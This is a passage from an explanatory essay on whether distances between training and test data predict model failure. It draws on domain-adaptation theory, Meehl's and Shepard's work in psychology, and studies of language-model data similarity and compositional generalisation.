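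A small distance doesn't guarantee low error even when P(Y|X) stays the same, as another construction in the impossibility paper shows. The inputs are numbered marks on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered marks, and their answers are all "no". The test inputs are the even-numbered marks, and their answers are all "yes" in one world and all "no" in the other. No input occurs in both sets, so in each world a single rule can fit both the training and test data. The marks are so close together that the HΔH-divergence for cut-off models is nearly 0, but a model that always answers "no" is again either entirely right or entirely wrong on the test inputs. Whatever model a learning algorithm produces, its test error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

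The paper uses such cases to prove that an unchanged rule does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even if the rule changes. The alternating marks are artificial, and most people would expect neighbouring inputs to have similar answers, but that is an assumption about the world. A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, finds that guarantees for an unchanged rule still require strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

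These theorems concern learning a good model. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a corresponding result about estimating an existing model's accuracy. The result assumes that we know the full training distribution, answers included, and exactly how often each input occurs in the test distribution. We can then determine the test accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for P(Y|X) on the test distribution. Knowing P(Y|X) would also tell us the best possible answer to every input. In general, then, determining a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best model, and more unlabelled data doesn't help.

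They illustrate this with an abstract case that could be either covariate shift or label shift. A medical example has the same structure. In January, half of a clinic's patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, compared with 30% of those without it. A model diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs and misdiagnoses 20% of patients. In February, the share who cough rises from 60% to 84%.

If flu has become more common but its symptoms have not changed, this is label shift. The new share of coughs then implies that 90% of patients have flu, and the model's error falls to 12%. If the clinic is attracting more people with coughs, and a cough is as good a sign of flu as it was in January, this is covariate shift and the error rises to 23%. We can calculate the error exactly once we know which of these happened, but we cannot work that out from the share of patients who cough, because it is the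 same in both cases. Any distance based on that share is also the same, so a method that relies on it and gives the right error in one case will give the wrong error in the other.

Changes in how inputs relate to answers also occur in benchmarks that look unchanged. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet whose photographs look much like the originals, but networks do worse on it. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides shift into two quantities. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, and correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels. The paper reports non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The formula for correlation shift compares the probability of each label given a feature in the two datasets, so calculating it requires labels for the test photographs.

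### What each distance depends on

The theoretical distances that track error more closely require us to know or assume more, beyond the data, about the models and the right answers.

Total variation and the Wasserstein distance both use the data alone. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Both measures can be large when nothing relevant has changed. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example in which the training inputs lie on the surface of a sphere and the test inputs on a larger sphere with the same centre. The models divide space with a flat plane through that centre. No input occurs in both sets, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance grows without limit as the outer sphere expands. But each plane divides both spheres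 in the same way, so a model that does well on one does equally well on the other. Ben-David and Blitzer's team also note that total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

The HΔH-divergence depends on the data and on a class of models. For the two spheres it is 0, because any two planes disagree equally often on each. Mansour and colleagues' discrepancy distance extends the divergence from right-or-wrong answers to other measures of loss, such as the squared difference between two predicted prices. Because both distances are set by the worst pair of models in the whole class, that pair may be unrelated to the model in use.

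Other measures therefore fix the model being assessed and vary only the one it is compared with. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines one such measure, the disparity discrepancy. It is easier to compute than the HΔH-divergence because the search covers single models instead of pairs, but the resulting bound still contains a version of λ.

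Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with another assumption. They define Δ(h, h′) as how often h and h′ disagree on the test distribution minus how often they disagree on the training distribution. If y* stands for the correct answers, then disagreeing with y* is being wrong, and

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

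The exact rise in error cannot be calculated because the correct labels, y*, are unknown on the test data. The method instead uses a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. Δ is the critic's rate of disagreement with the model on test inputs minus its rate on training inputs. If the largest Δ found is 0.15, the method takes 15 percentage points as the upper limit on the rise in error. The critic has to be simple, because an unrestricted one could disagree with the model on every test input, which would make the limit useless.

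The bound holds if the correct answers disagree with the model no more than the critic does. In their experiments on image datasets, it held almost every time, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%, and the few exceptions all involved one type of learned representation. They note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the bound is exactly as secure as the assumption. This isn't circular, because they compute the bound before seeing the correct answers and it can turn out to be wrong, but confirming it for a new test set requires those answers.

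In the vehicle example, a critic that disagrees with the model about buses gives a Δ of 0.49 in the city of buses, even though the model's error hasn't changed there. If the correct labels y* replace the critic, Δ becomes one error rate minus another, and it is 0.49 in the city of bicycles and 0 in the city of buses. This is the first measure that separates the two cities for any class of models.

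Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent builds error into the definition. The excess error of a model, written E, is how much worse it does than the best model in the class. The exponent from S to T is the smallest ρ for which some reasonably small constant C satisfies

C · E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^ρ for every h in H

If ρ and C are both 1, a model within one percentage point of the best on the training distribution is also within one point of the best on the test distribution. If ρ is 2 instead, it may be up to 10 points off. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent as reducing the value of training data, so that n training examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) examples from the test distribution. With a ρ of 2, ten thousand training examples are worth about a hundred from the test distribution.

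The exponent from S to T can differ from the exponent from T to S, whereas total variation and the Wasserstein distance are the same in both directions. Suppose the task is to find a cut-off on a line, and one distribution has few cases near it. A model trained on that distribution will place the cut-off imprecisely, which leads to more errors if the test distribution has many cases there. Training on the distribution with many cases near the cut-off and testing on the other is easier.

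But calculating the exponent from its definition requires the test errors of every model in the class. The exponent describes how failures on the two distributions are related, and it can't be used to predict those failures from inputs. Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a marginal version that counts, instead of errors, disagreements with the model that is best on the training distribution, so it needs no test answers. Their result linking this version to test error assumes that the same model is also best on the test distribution and that the noise in the answers meets a certain condition.

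### Similar in which respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this point in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that calling two things similar conveys almost no information until one names the respects in which they are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose.

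Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more alike if any grouping counts as a property. In a world of three things, any two belong together in exactly two groups, the pair and the trio, so every pair shares the same number of properties. For some pairs to be more alike than others, some properties have to matter more, and the things themselves don't determine which.

Each distance above makes that choice. Total variation counts every change in probability equally. The Wasserstein distance requires someone to decide how far apart two photographs are, which depends on whether they compare pixels, brightness or the objects shown. The HΔH-divergence counts only changes that affect how often models in the class disagree. The respects that matter for predicting failure are those the model's errors depend on. Without the test answers, people have to assume what these are, perhaps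 from earlier tests.

Nobody can guarantee that a distance computed without the right answers will track failure unless they also assume something about the shift. Such distances may still predict failure in practice, because the impossibility proofs need only one possible world in which a method goes wrong, and that world may be rare or may never occur. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that anyone who relies on a method because it worked in past experiments implicitly assumes that the conditions behind its success will continue. They compare this to the philosophical problem of when to trust a pattern that has held so far, and cite Hume.

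Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every shift. In the same paper, they propose a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence on unlabelled test cases. On most of their benchmarks, including corrupted photographs and newly collected ones, its estimates were off by less than six percentage points on average. When the test photographs showed subgroups missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of a familiar animal, the average error was between about 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset.

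## What test would show that a distance measure predicts failure and does not merely restate it?

Where nothing guarantees that a distance predicts failure, only an experiment can show whether it does. Anyone who has seen the failures can easily spoil the experiment by adjusting the distance until it fits them, because the fit will then look like a prediction. Psychologists faced this problem twice in the twentieth century, first with rewards and later with similarity, and both of their solutions can be applied to models.

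### Rewards that work in more than one place

Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying results. Later psychologists called such a result a reinforcer and defined it as anything that strengthens the action it follows. In a 1947 review, Leo Postman warned that this kind of definition risks circularity. If sunflower seeds count as a reinforcer because a rat learned to fetch them, then saying that the rat learned because the seeds are a reinforcer only restates that it learned.

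Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied that the definition and the explanation can come from different experiments. He imagined a Martian who knows nothing about hunger or pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. After some practice the rat turns right nearly every time. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo across the campus and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns.

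So far he has a fact about one maze, and calling the seeds a reinforcer adds nothing to it. But he can predict that the seeds will also get hungry rats to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles before he has seen any rat rewarded for doing so, and each prediction could be wrong.

Meehl split the law of effect into two claims, neither of which follows from the definition of a reinforcer. The Weak Law holds that whatever reinforces one action will reinforce every action the animal can learn. A stimulus that strengthened lever-pressing but could not strengthen chain-pulling would count against it. The Strong Law holds that all such learning requires a reinforcer of this kind, so a rat that learned without any known reinforcer would count against it.

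Whenever the seeds failed to teach an action, a defender of the Weak Law could still protect the law by saying that rats can't learn that action. Meehl prevented this by defining a learnable action as one that some kind of experience strengthens, with no mention of reinforcers. The defender then has to establish separately whether rats can learn to pull chains.

The same approach could give even a failure-defined distance some testable content. Someone might call a set of photographs far because one network failed on it, and then predict that other networks trained on the same data will fail on it too. That prediction can be tested because the definition doesn't guarantee it. In the example with two models and three test sets, the prediction would have done badly on set B, where model 1 got 30% of cases wrong and model 2 only 10%, its best result.

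### A map made from mistakes

Roger Shepard's *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987) derives distances from the same responses they were meant to explain, yet still makes a claim that could have been false. Shepard studied how readily a response learned for one stimulus, such as a colour or a spoken sound, carries over to another. He treated two stimuli as close if people or animals often responded to one as they had learned to respond to the other.

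His method, multidimensional scaling, starts from a table of how often people confuse each pair of stimuli. A program places the stimuli as points on a map and moves them until the pairs people confuse most often lie closest together.

Distances on a flat map fitted to how often people confuse pairs of stimuli do not merely restate those confusions, because the map has too few free numbers to match most confusion tables. Twenty stimuli form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the table has 190 values. The map gives each stimulus two coordinates, or 40 in all, but three of these are arbitrary because sliding or turning the whole map changes no distance. The remaining 37 numbers can't reproduce most tables of 190 values. For example, if people confused every pair among four of the stimuli equally often, no flat map could show it exactly, because at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance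 apart.

This argument works only if the map has few dimensions relative to the number of stimuli. Three stimuli on a flat map have six coordinates for three pairs, so the map can match almost any table of distances. The same is true of twenty stimuli on a map with 19 dimensions, which have 380 coordinates for 190 pairs. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* cites work by Bennett and Hays showing that the constraint tightens as points are added while the number of dimensions stays fixed, even if only the order of the distances is known. A distance defined by failure has one free number for every result, so it can fit any set of results.

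A small map can also make predictions. Adding a 21st stimulus to a two-dimensional map of 20 creates 20 new pairs but only two new coordinates. If we know how confusion relates to distance, we could place the new stimulus by measuring how often people confuse it with five of the old ones, then use the map to predict how often they confuse it with the other 15.

### The exponential law and its critics

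Scaling of this kind assumes that generalisation falls as distance grows, but not how quickly. Shepard plotted generalisation against distance for twelve sets of data and found that it fell roughly exponentially in each. With g for the strength of generalisation and d for distance,

g(d) = e^(−λd)

λ sets how fast generalisation falls with distance. If λ is 0.69, generalisation halves with each unit of distance, to 50% at a distance of 1 and 25% at 2. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) cites evidence that includes confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes, and between colours, the last in pigeons as well as people.

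Shepard also had a theoretical reason to expect such a curve, which Shepard and Kannappan later built into a simple neural network in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (1991). Suppose an animal finds that one berry is edible. It can assume the berry lies in a region of the map where everything is edible, without knowing the region's size or where its edges are. On a one-dimensional map, a region of length s that contains the first berry will also contain a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. Every region is likely to include very close berries, but only the largest include distant ones. Averaged over many possible sizes, the probability drops steeply at first and then levels off.

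Robert Nosofsky (1988) disputed the exact shape of Shepard's curve. His data on how people identify and categorise stimuli fitted a Gaussian, in which similarity depends on the square of the distance. A Gaussian is almost flat at very short distances, where an exponential is steepest. The two accounts may be compatible, since Shepard had pointed out that adding noise to an exponential produces something close to a Gaussian.

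Nosofsky derived a map from one set of results and used it to predict how people would perform in four categorisation conditions with the same stimuli. This combines Shepard's map with Meehl's demand for a second situation. Nosofsky also assumed that people can stretch or shrink the map by attending more to some features than others. That is plausible, but if researchers choose the amount of stretching to fit the categorisation results, those results are no longer a fully independent test of the map.

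Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They analysed 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, and collected 390,819 ratings of how likely one animal or plant was to have an invented enzyme if another had it. The 120 pictures in each category form 7,140 pairs. The researchers mapped the pictures in four dimensions, so 480 coordinates had to account for each set of ratings for those pairs.

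For similarity, the exponential curve explained 85% of the variation in the animal table, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables. A straight line explained 78%, 44% and 51%. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential, so the data are stronger evidence for a steep fall that then levels off than for Shepard's exact formula. The exponential fit the enzyme judgements less well, explaining only 52%, 32% and 20% of their variation.

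Marjieh and colleagues also found that similarity and enzyme judgements correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. A distance built from similarity ratings would therefore predict the enzyme judgements fairly well for animals and poorly for vegetables. But part of the shortfall is noise, which no distance can predict. When the researchers split the enzyme ratings for vegetables into random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19. Estimates of a model's accuracy from a small test set have the same problem.

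*Is Generalization General?* (Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch, 2026) complicates the idea that generalisation always weakens with distance. The researchers taught people to give different answers to two shades of grey, then tested them on eight shades. Most people's responses grew stronger beyond the shade they had learned, as if they had learned a rule such as "the darker, the more likely". This rule-like pattern was more common when the researchers asked people to weigh both answers against each other than when they asked about one answer alone.

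The result suggests that a learner with the right rule can do well far from its examples, and that a test's format can change the relation between distance and performance. It doesn't refute Shepard, whose theory concerned learning from a single stimulus, and Lee and colleagues think their results mostly support him. They also plotted responses against the physical shades rather than psychological distances.

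### From psychology to models

Meehl and Shepard together suggest how to test a distance measure for machine-learning models. Researchers first fix the conditions of the test, as in the Tower of Hanoi example. They also write down the formula for the distance, the threshold above which a test set counts as far, and what counts as failure. Failure might mean accuracy more than ten percentage points below the model's accuracy on ordinary data. Publishing these choices in advance makes later changes visible. Lee and colleagues did this by registering their experiments before running them.

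Most measures have some free parameters. A distance between activations requires choosing a layer of the network, and a distance between photographs might need weights for brightness and blur. Researchers can use failures to set these parameters, as long as they then test the measure on different shifts and models. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory and colleagues fitted their predictor on some shifts and tested it on others.

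The second group has to differ enough from the group used to tune the measure. If researchers tune a measure on photographs with light and heavy blur, medium blur is hardly new, and ten networks with the same design and training data will probably make many of the same mistakes. A stricter test would be to tune the measure on blurred and brightened photographs with one family of networks, then apply it to night scenes and newly collected pictures with another family. This matters because, in Dang and colleagues' results, cut-offs tuned on eight kinds of threat worked less well on a ninth.

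For a model-relative measure, the researchers keep the formula and the threshold the same and compute the distances afresh for each new network.

The measure also has to predict failure better than a baseline that takes less computation, usually the model's average confidence. If a classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90% on one test set and 65% on another, the simplest forecast is that it will do worse on the second. This forecast takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces these probabilities. An elaborate distance measure that only matches this forecast may be valid, but there is little reason to use it.

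### Forty test sets

Suppose researchers fix their distance measure and use it to label 40 held-out test sets, 20 as far and 20 as near. They then score the model and find it fails on 14 of the far sets and 5 of the near ones. The table compares this with a measure that defines distance by failure, applied to the same results.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked far in advance | 14 | 6 | 70% |
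| Marked near in advance | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Called far because the model failed | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Called near because the model succeeded | 0 | 21 | 0% |

The model failed on 19 of the 40 sets, a base rate of 47.5%. This is the best estimate of the chance of failure on a set drawn at random from the 40 when its distance is unknown. The failure rate was 70% for far sets and 25% for near ones, 22.5 percentage points above and below the base rate. If the researchers had predicted failure for every far set and success for every near one, they would have been right about 29 sets, or 72.5%. If they had predicted success for every set, they would have been right about 21, or 52.5%, so using the distance improves accuracy by 20 percentage points.

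Luck would rarely produce such a table. If someone labelled 20 of the 40 test sets "far" at random, those 20 would include at least 14 of the 19 failures about once in 190 attempts. This calculation assumes that the researchers chose a single measure in advance. If they had tried 20 unrelated and useless measures and reported only the best, the chance of a table at least this good would be about 10%, and with 100 measures about 41%. The calculation also assumes that the test sets are independent. Forty sets made by altering the same photographs in different ways provide much less evidence than forty separate collections.

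The failure-defined measure scores perfectly, but its two zeros were certain before anyone ran the model. It gives no forecast for a 41st test set, just as it gave none for set D in the earlier example. The first measure does give one, a failure rate of 70% or 25%, depending on the set's distance.

Suppose the researchers had instead marked the 20 sets with the lowest average confidence, and the model had failed on 15 of these and 4 of the rest. Confidence would have predicted the outcome correctly for 31 sets and the distance for 29, so the simpler method would have done better. The distance might still be useful if it predicted failures that confidence missed. If it had marked 3 of those 4 sets as far, the researchers would have reason to combine the two measures, but the combination would be a new measure with its own free parameters and would need its own test.

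The 70% failure rate among far sets also depends on which sets the researchers chose. If they picked many sets because earlier models had failed on them, failures will be more common in the experiment than in use. The far sets included 14 of the 19 failures (74%) and 6 of the 21 successes (29%). Suppose these two shares stay the same in a setting where the model fails on only 50 sets in 1,000. About 37 of the failures and 271 of the successes would be far, so only 12% of the far sets would be failures, compared with about 2% of the near ones. The distance would still separate riskier sets from safer ones, but 70% would be far too high an estimate of the failure rate among far sets.

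### Two kinds of miss

Researchers should publish both the six far sets on which the model succeeded and the five near sets on which it failed, because each group tests a different claim. The six far successes are exceptions to the claim that models fail when the data are far, which resembles Meehl's Weak Law. The five near failures are exceptions to the claim that models fail only when the data are far, which resembles his Strong Law. People rely on something like this second claim when they hear of a failure and conclude that the case must have been outside the training distribution. A paper that reported only the failure rate among far sets would not test the second claim.

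The two kinds of miss also tend to have different causes. When the model succeeds on a far set, the set may contain a large but harmless change, like the city where buses replaced cars. When the model fails on a near set, the set may contain familiar inputs whose correct answers have changed, which no comparison of inputs can reveal. The inputs may also have changed in a way the measure does not capture, in which case the researchers can improve the measure.

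As with runtime monitors, false alarms and missed errors also do different amounts of harm. A hospital might accept a lower threshold, which raises more false alarms, in order to miss fewer errors, but it can only choose sensibly if it knows how often both occur.

### Criterion contamination

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, criterion contamination occurs when knowledge of a prediction influences the outcome used to check it. Suppose a company checks whether an aptitude test predicts good work by comparing applicants' scores with their managers' ratings a year later. Managers who have seen the scores may rate high scorers more generously, which would make the test appear to predict performance even if it measures nothing useful. The company can prevent this by hiding the scores from the managers. Contamination can also occur in a test of a distance measure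 if the people grading a model's ambiguous answers know which questions are supposed to be far, or if researchers look for labelling mistakes only in near sets where the model failed. The outcome can also influence the prediction, as when someone picks a layer or threshold after seeing the accuracies. A measure that defines distance by failure is the extreme case, because its prediction is a copy of the outcome.

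### Revising a measure after it fails

One objection is that these precautions are unrealistic, because researchers who find that their model failed on five near sets will look for what those sets have in common and change the measure. If everyone does this, failures eventually shape every distance measure, and predictive measures seem to differ from failure-defined ones only in degree.

Meehl faced the same objection, because defenders of the law of effect also looked for new explanations when it seemed to fail. If a rat learned something without food or water, they suggested it had received a secondary reinforcer, meaning something it had learned to value because it had accompanied food. Meehl saw no harm in this so long as other experiments could confirm the suggestion. Researchers can check the claim that a click acted as a reward, because it implies that the rat had earlier heard the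 click along with food or something else already known to be rewarding. They would have nothing to check if the claim were only that there must have been some reward.

Suppose a distance measure that compares only colour and texture classes 20 test sets as far and 20 as near. The model fails on 14 of the far sets (70%) and five of the near ones (25%). Four of those five near sets contain objects photographed upside down. The researchers add a term for orientation, which moves those four sets from near to far and leaves the other 36 where they were. The model now fails on 18 of 24 far sets (75%) and one of 16 near sets (about 6%), so the measure looks much better than before.

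The researchers added the orientation term to produce this improvement, so the improvement is not evidence for the revised measure. But the measure also implies that other networks will tend to fail on upside-down objects in photographs nobody has tested. If the researchers stop changing the measure and use it to forecast failures on 40 new test sets, the orientation term may improve the forecasts, or it may make them worse by marking many harmless sets as far. Better forecasts on these new sets would count fully as evidence for the measure, even though the idea for the term came from a failure.

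Once researchers use the new test sets to revise the measure, they need more new sets to test the revision. If they keep reusing the same 40 sets, they can add terms until the measure counts every failure as far, and by then it may have as many terms as there are failures. Counting the terms helps to show when this is happening, as it did with the coordinates of Shepard's map. A single orientation term is worth keeping if it correctly predicts a dozen new failures, but adding five terms that each account for one old failure is close to listing exceptions.

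A vague measure never needs revising, because no result contradicts it. Meehl admitted that the Strong Law of Effect would be difficult to refute by experiment as long as its supporters stated it without amounts or times. His example was latent learning experiments, in which rats explore a maze without food and then make far fewer errors once food appears. Many psychologists took this as evidence that the rats had learned the maze without a reward, but the drop in errors came after the food reward, so the law as stated survived. The claim that models fail far from their training data is equally hard to refute until someone specifies how far.

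## Do distances between inputs predict where models fail?

Many people expect a language model to do well on text that resembles its training data and badly on text that doesn't. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, call this the similarity hypothesis. To test it, they chose models whose training text is public. Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. T5 v1.1 XL was trained on C4, another large collection. Flan-T5 XL is a T5 model trained further on more than 1,800 tasks.

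They measured similarity in several ways. The simplest compares how often words, or pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams), occur in the test data and in the training data. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies, the KL-divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / Q(w) )

The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical. If one text uses two words equally often and the other uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

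Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent documents. A separate network, Sentence-T5, produces them so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test question, Yauney and colleagues found the most similar document in the entire training set, which for C4 meant searching 365 million documents. They also averaged the question's similarity to its 1,000 closest documents. Another measure, MAUVE, uses embeddings to compare two whole collections and gives a higher score when they are more alike.

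None of these measures uses the model being assessed. For contrast, they also included two that do: the perplexity of the question and the perplexity of the correct answer given the question.

### One task in several languages

They began with a task whose difficulty they could hold roughly constant. The model read 1,000 posts from two Stack Exchange forums, one on bicycles and one on theoretical computer science, and had to decide which forum each post came from. They used Google Translate to put the posts into other languages. They also used XNLI, an existing multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another.

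Pythia did best in English, the language whose word frequencies were closest to those of the Pile. It did worse in all the others, which were much farther away, although the KL-divergence could not finely distinguish among them. When Yauney and colleagues translated only part of each text, accuracy tended to fall smoothly as the translated share grew. Machine translation adds its own mistakes, so the difficulty was not perfectly constant, but these results fit the similarity hypothesis.

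### Many tasks in one language

The next test used most of the 18 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection that includes logic puzzles and questions about code. The researchers correlated six similarity measures with the scores of the three models. They tested the two T5 models both with no examples in the prompt and with two, which made 30 correlations. None was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the conventional 5% threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to about 0.17%. The researchers used the correction because one or two of 30 correlations could pass the 5% threshold by chance.

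The table gives the rank correlations for the models prompted without examples, and the sign each correlation should have if tasks closer to the training data are easier.

| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram KL-divergence | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Similarity of closest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
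| Average of 1,000 closest documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. With so few tasks, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant, and the −0.67 for Flan-T5 would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. Flan-T5 also performed best of the three models, so word frequencies may matter more for capable models. But for the other two models, most of the correlations are close to zero or have the wrong sign.

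Perplexity that includes the correct answer can be nearly circular for similar questions and still be a poor guide to which of two tasks is harder, as in the last row. In a multiple-choice task, the model picks the most probable of the options. If it gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only alternative 1%, it is correct, with a perplexity of 50. If it gives the right answer 40% and the alternative 60%, it is wrong, with a perplexity of 2.5. Tasks also differ in the length and wording of their options, which affects perplexity.

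The measures also disagreed. MAUVE and the similarity of the closest document both use Sentence-T5 embeddings, and both should rise as texts become more alike. Across the BIG-bench tasks, their correlation was −0.38 for the Pile and −0.48 for C4. Neither correlation is significant, but neither suggests that the two measure the same thing. Someone who attributes a failure to a task being unlike the training data could therefore often find one measure that supports the explanation and another that doesn't.

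Differences in difficulty can hide an effect of distance. Suppose four tasks lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each unit of distance lowers a model's accuracy by five percentage points. Without this effect, the model would score 60%, 95%, 75% and 92%, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Its actual scores are 55%, 85%, 60% and 72%. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy is +0.4, so the farther tasks look easier even though distance lowered every score.

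Yauney and colleagues tried to remove this problem by comparing questions within each task. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to their nearest document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong, and the same was true for T5 and C4. They also tested a T5 model with extra training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Its accuracy on a question was unrelated to the question's similarity to either the original or the extra training data.

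### Bicycles before noon

Difficulty can change greatly while similarity to the Pile stays nearly the same. When the model was asked instead whether the author of each forum post had published it before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance in every language, because the text of a post about bicycles contains almost no information about the time of day. The posts were the same, so no measure of the text alone could have predicted this drop.

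Yauney and colleagues call similarity a common "post-hoc justification for performance" and consider it misleading. They don't claim to have disproved that similarity to the training data affects performance. The benchmark tasks may all be so similar to that data that the differences in similarity are too small to matter. The largest models they tested had about seven billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and similarity might matter more above some size. If a model fails or succeeds at every task, its results can't reveal any effect of similarity.

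The results on forum posts suggest that a distance between inputs is likely to work when the test sets are about equally hard apart from the shift, and the shift changes something the task requires. Translation meets both conditions, since the question stays the same and a model can't sort posts it can't read. The time-of-day task doesn't meet the first condition. The comparison of individual questions probably doesn't meet the second, because the closest document in the Pile may share a question's topic without containing anything that helps answer it.

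Word frequency is more useful when it is measured on the words an answer depends on. Yauney and colleagues cite work by Razeghi, Kandpal and others which found that models answer arithmetic and factual questions correctly more often when the numbers or names in them are frequent in the training data. The arithmetic questions hardly vary in difficulty, since adding 24 to a number is about as hard as adding 23. For the factual questions, a model can only recall a fact about a person if it has read about that person.

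### New combinations of familiar parts

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) designed a distance that comes close to meeting both conditions. Their task was to turn English questions into queries for Freebase, a public database of facts. They generated 239,357 questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules produced each one. They call a single rule an atom and a combination of rules a compound. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

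To compare the training and test sets, they used the Chernoff coefficient. If a compound k makes up a share p_k of the training compounds and q_k of the test compounds, then

C_α = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

and the compound divergence is 1 − C_α, with α set to 0.1. A low α makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. For example, a compound that makes up half of the test set adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set. It still adds 0.34 if it makes up only 1% of the training set, but it adds nothing if it is absent. Atom divergence has the same form with α set to 0.5, which gives more weight to matching frequencies.

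Keysers and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets in many ways, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 while the compound divergence ranged from 0 to about 0.7. They trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on each split. They chose the training settings on a random split so that the shift could not influence them.

All three networks scored above 97% on random divisions of the data, but averaged between 14.9% and 18.9% at the greatest compound divergence. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²). The difference in length between training and test examples, a more obvious explanation, accounted for only 11% to 22%.

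This is one of the strongest results for any distance between inputs, but compound divergence does not fully explain the networks' scores. Three divisions had nearly equal compound divergence, between 0.69 and 0.71, yet the networks scored 29% to 37% on one of them and averaged below 20% over all three. A division by output length was also harder than expected from its compound divergence.

The curve also changes from task to task. SCAN is a simpler dataset in which networks turn commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. Accuracy on SCAN stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, whereas accuracy on the Freebase questions had already dropped by that point. A curve fitted to one dataset would mispredict accuracy on the other, even though distance puts the test sets in roughly the right order in both.

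The same rules generate a question and its correct query, so calculating compound divergence requires knowing how the correct answers are built, but not what the model answered. Researchers can therefore use it only for tasks whose structure they know in this much detail, which they rarely do for ordinary text.

Keysers and colleagues tested networks trained only on this task. *\*-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same negative correlation appears in networks designed to handle new combinations. Neither result shows whether the correlation would hold for a large language model that has already seen most such combinations elsewhere.

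### Generated pictures at measured distances

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) created the shift with an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. They drew training pictures from one region of the possible codes and test pictures from regions that differed from it by increasing amounts. The pictures resembled those in CIFAR-10 or in ten of the ImageNet classes, and the shifted ones looked much like the originals to a human eye.

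They knew the size of the shift in the codes because they had set it, but they also measured distance between the pictures themselves. For each test picture x, they found the nearest training picture y, and averaged over all M test pictures:

distance = (1/M) Σ min over y of d(x, y)

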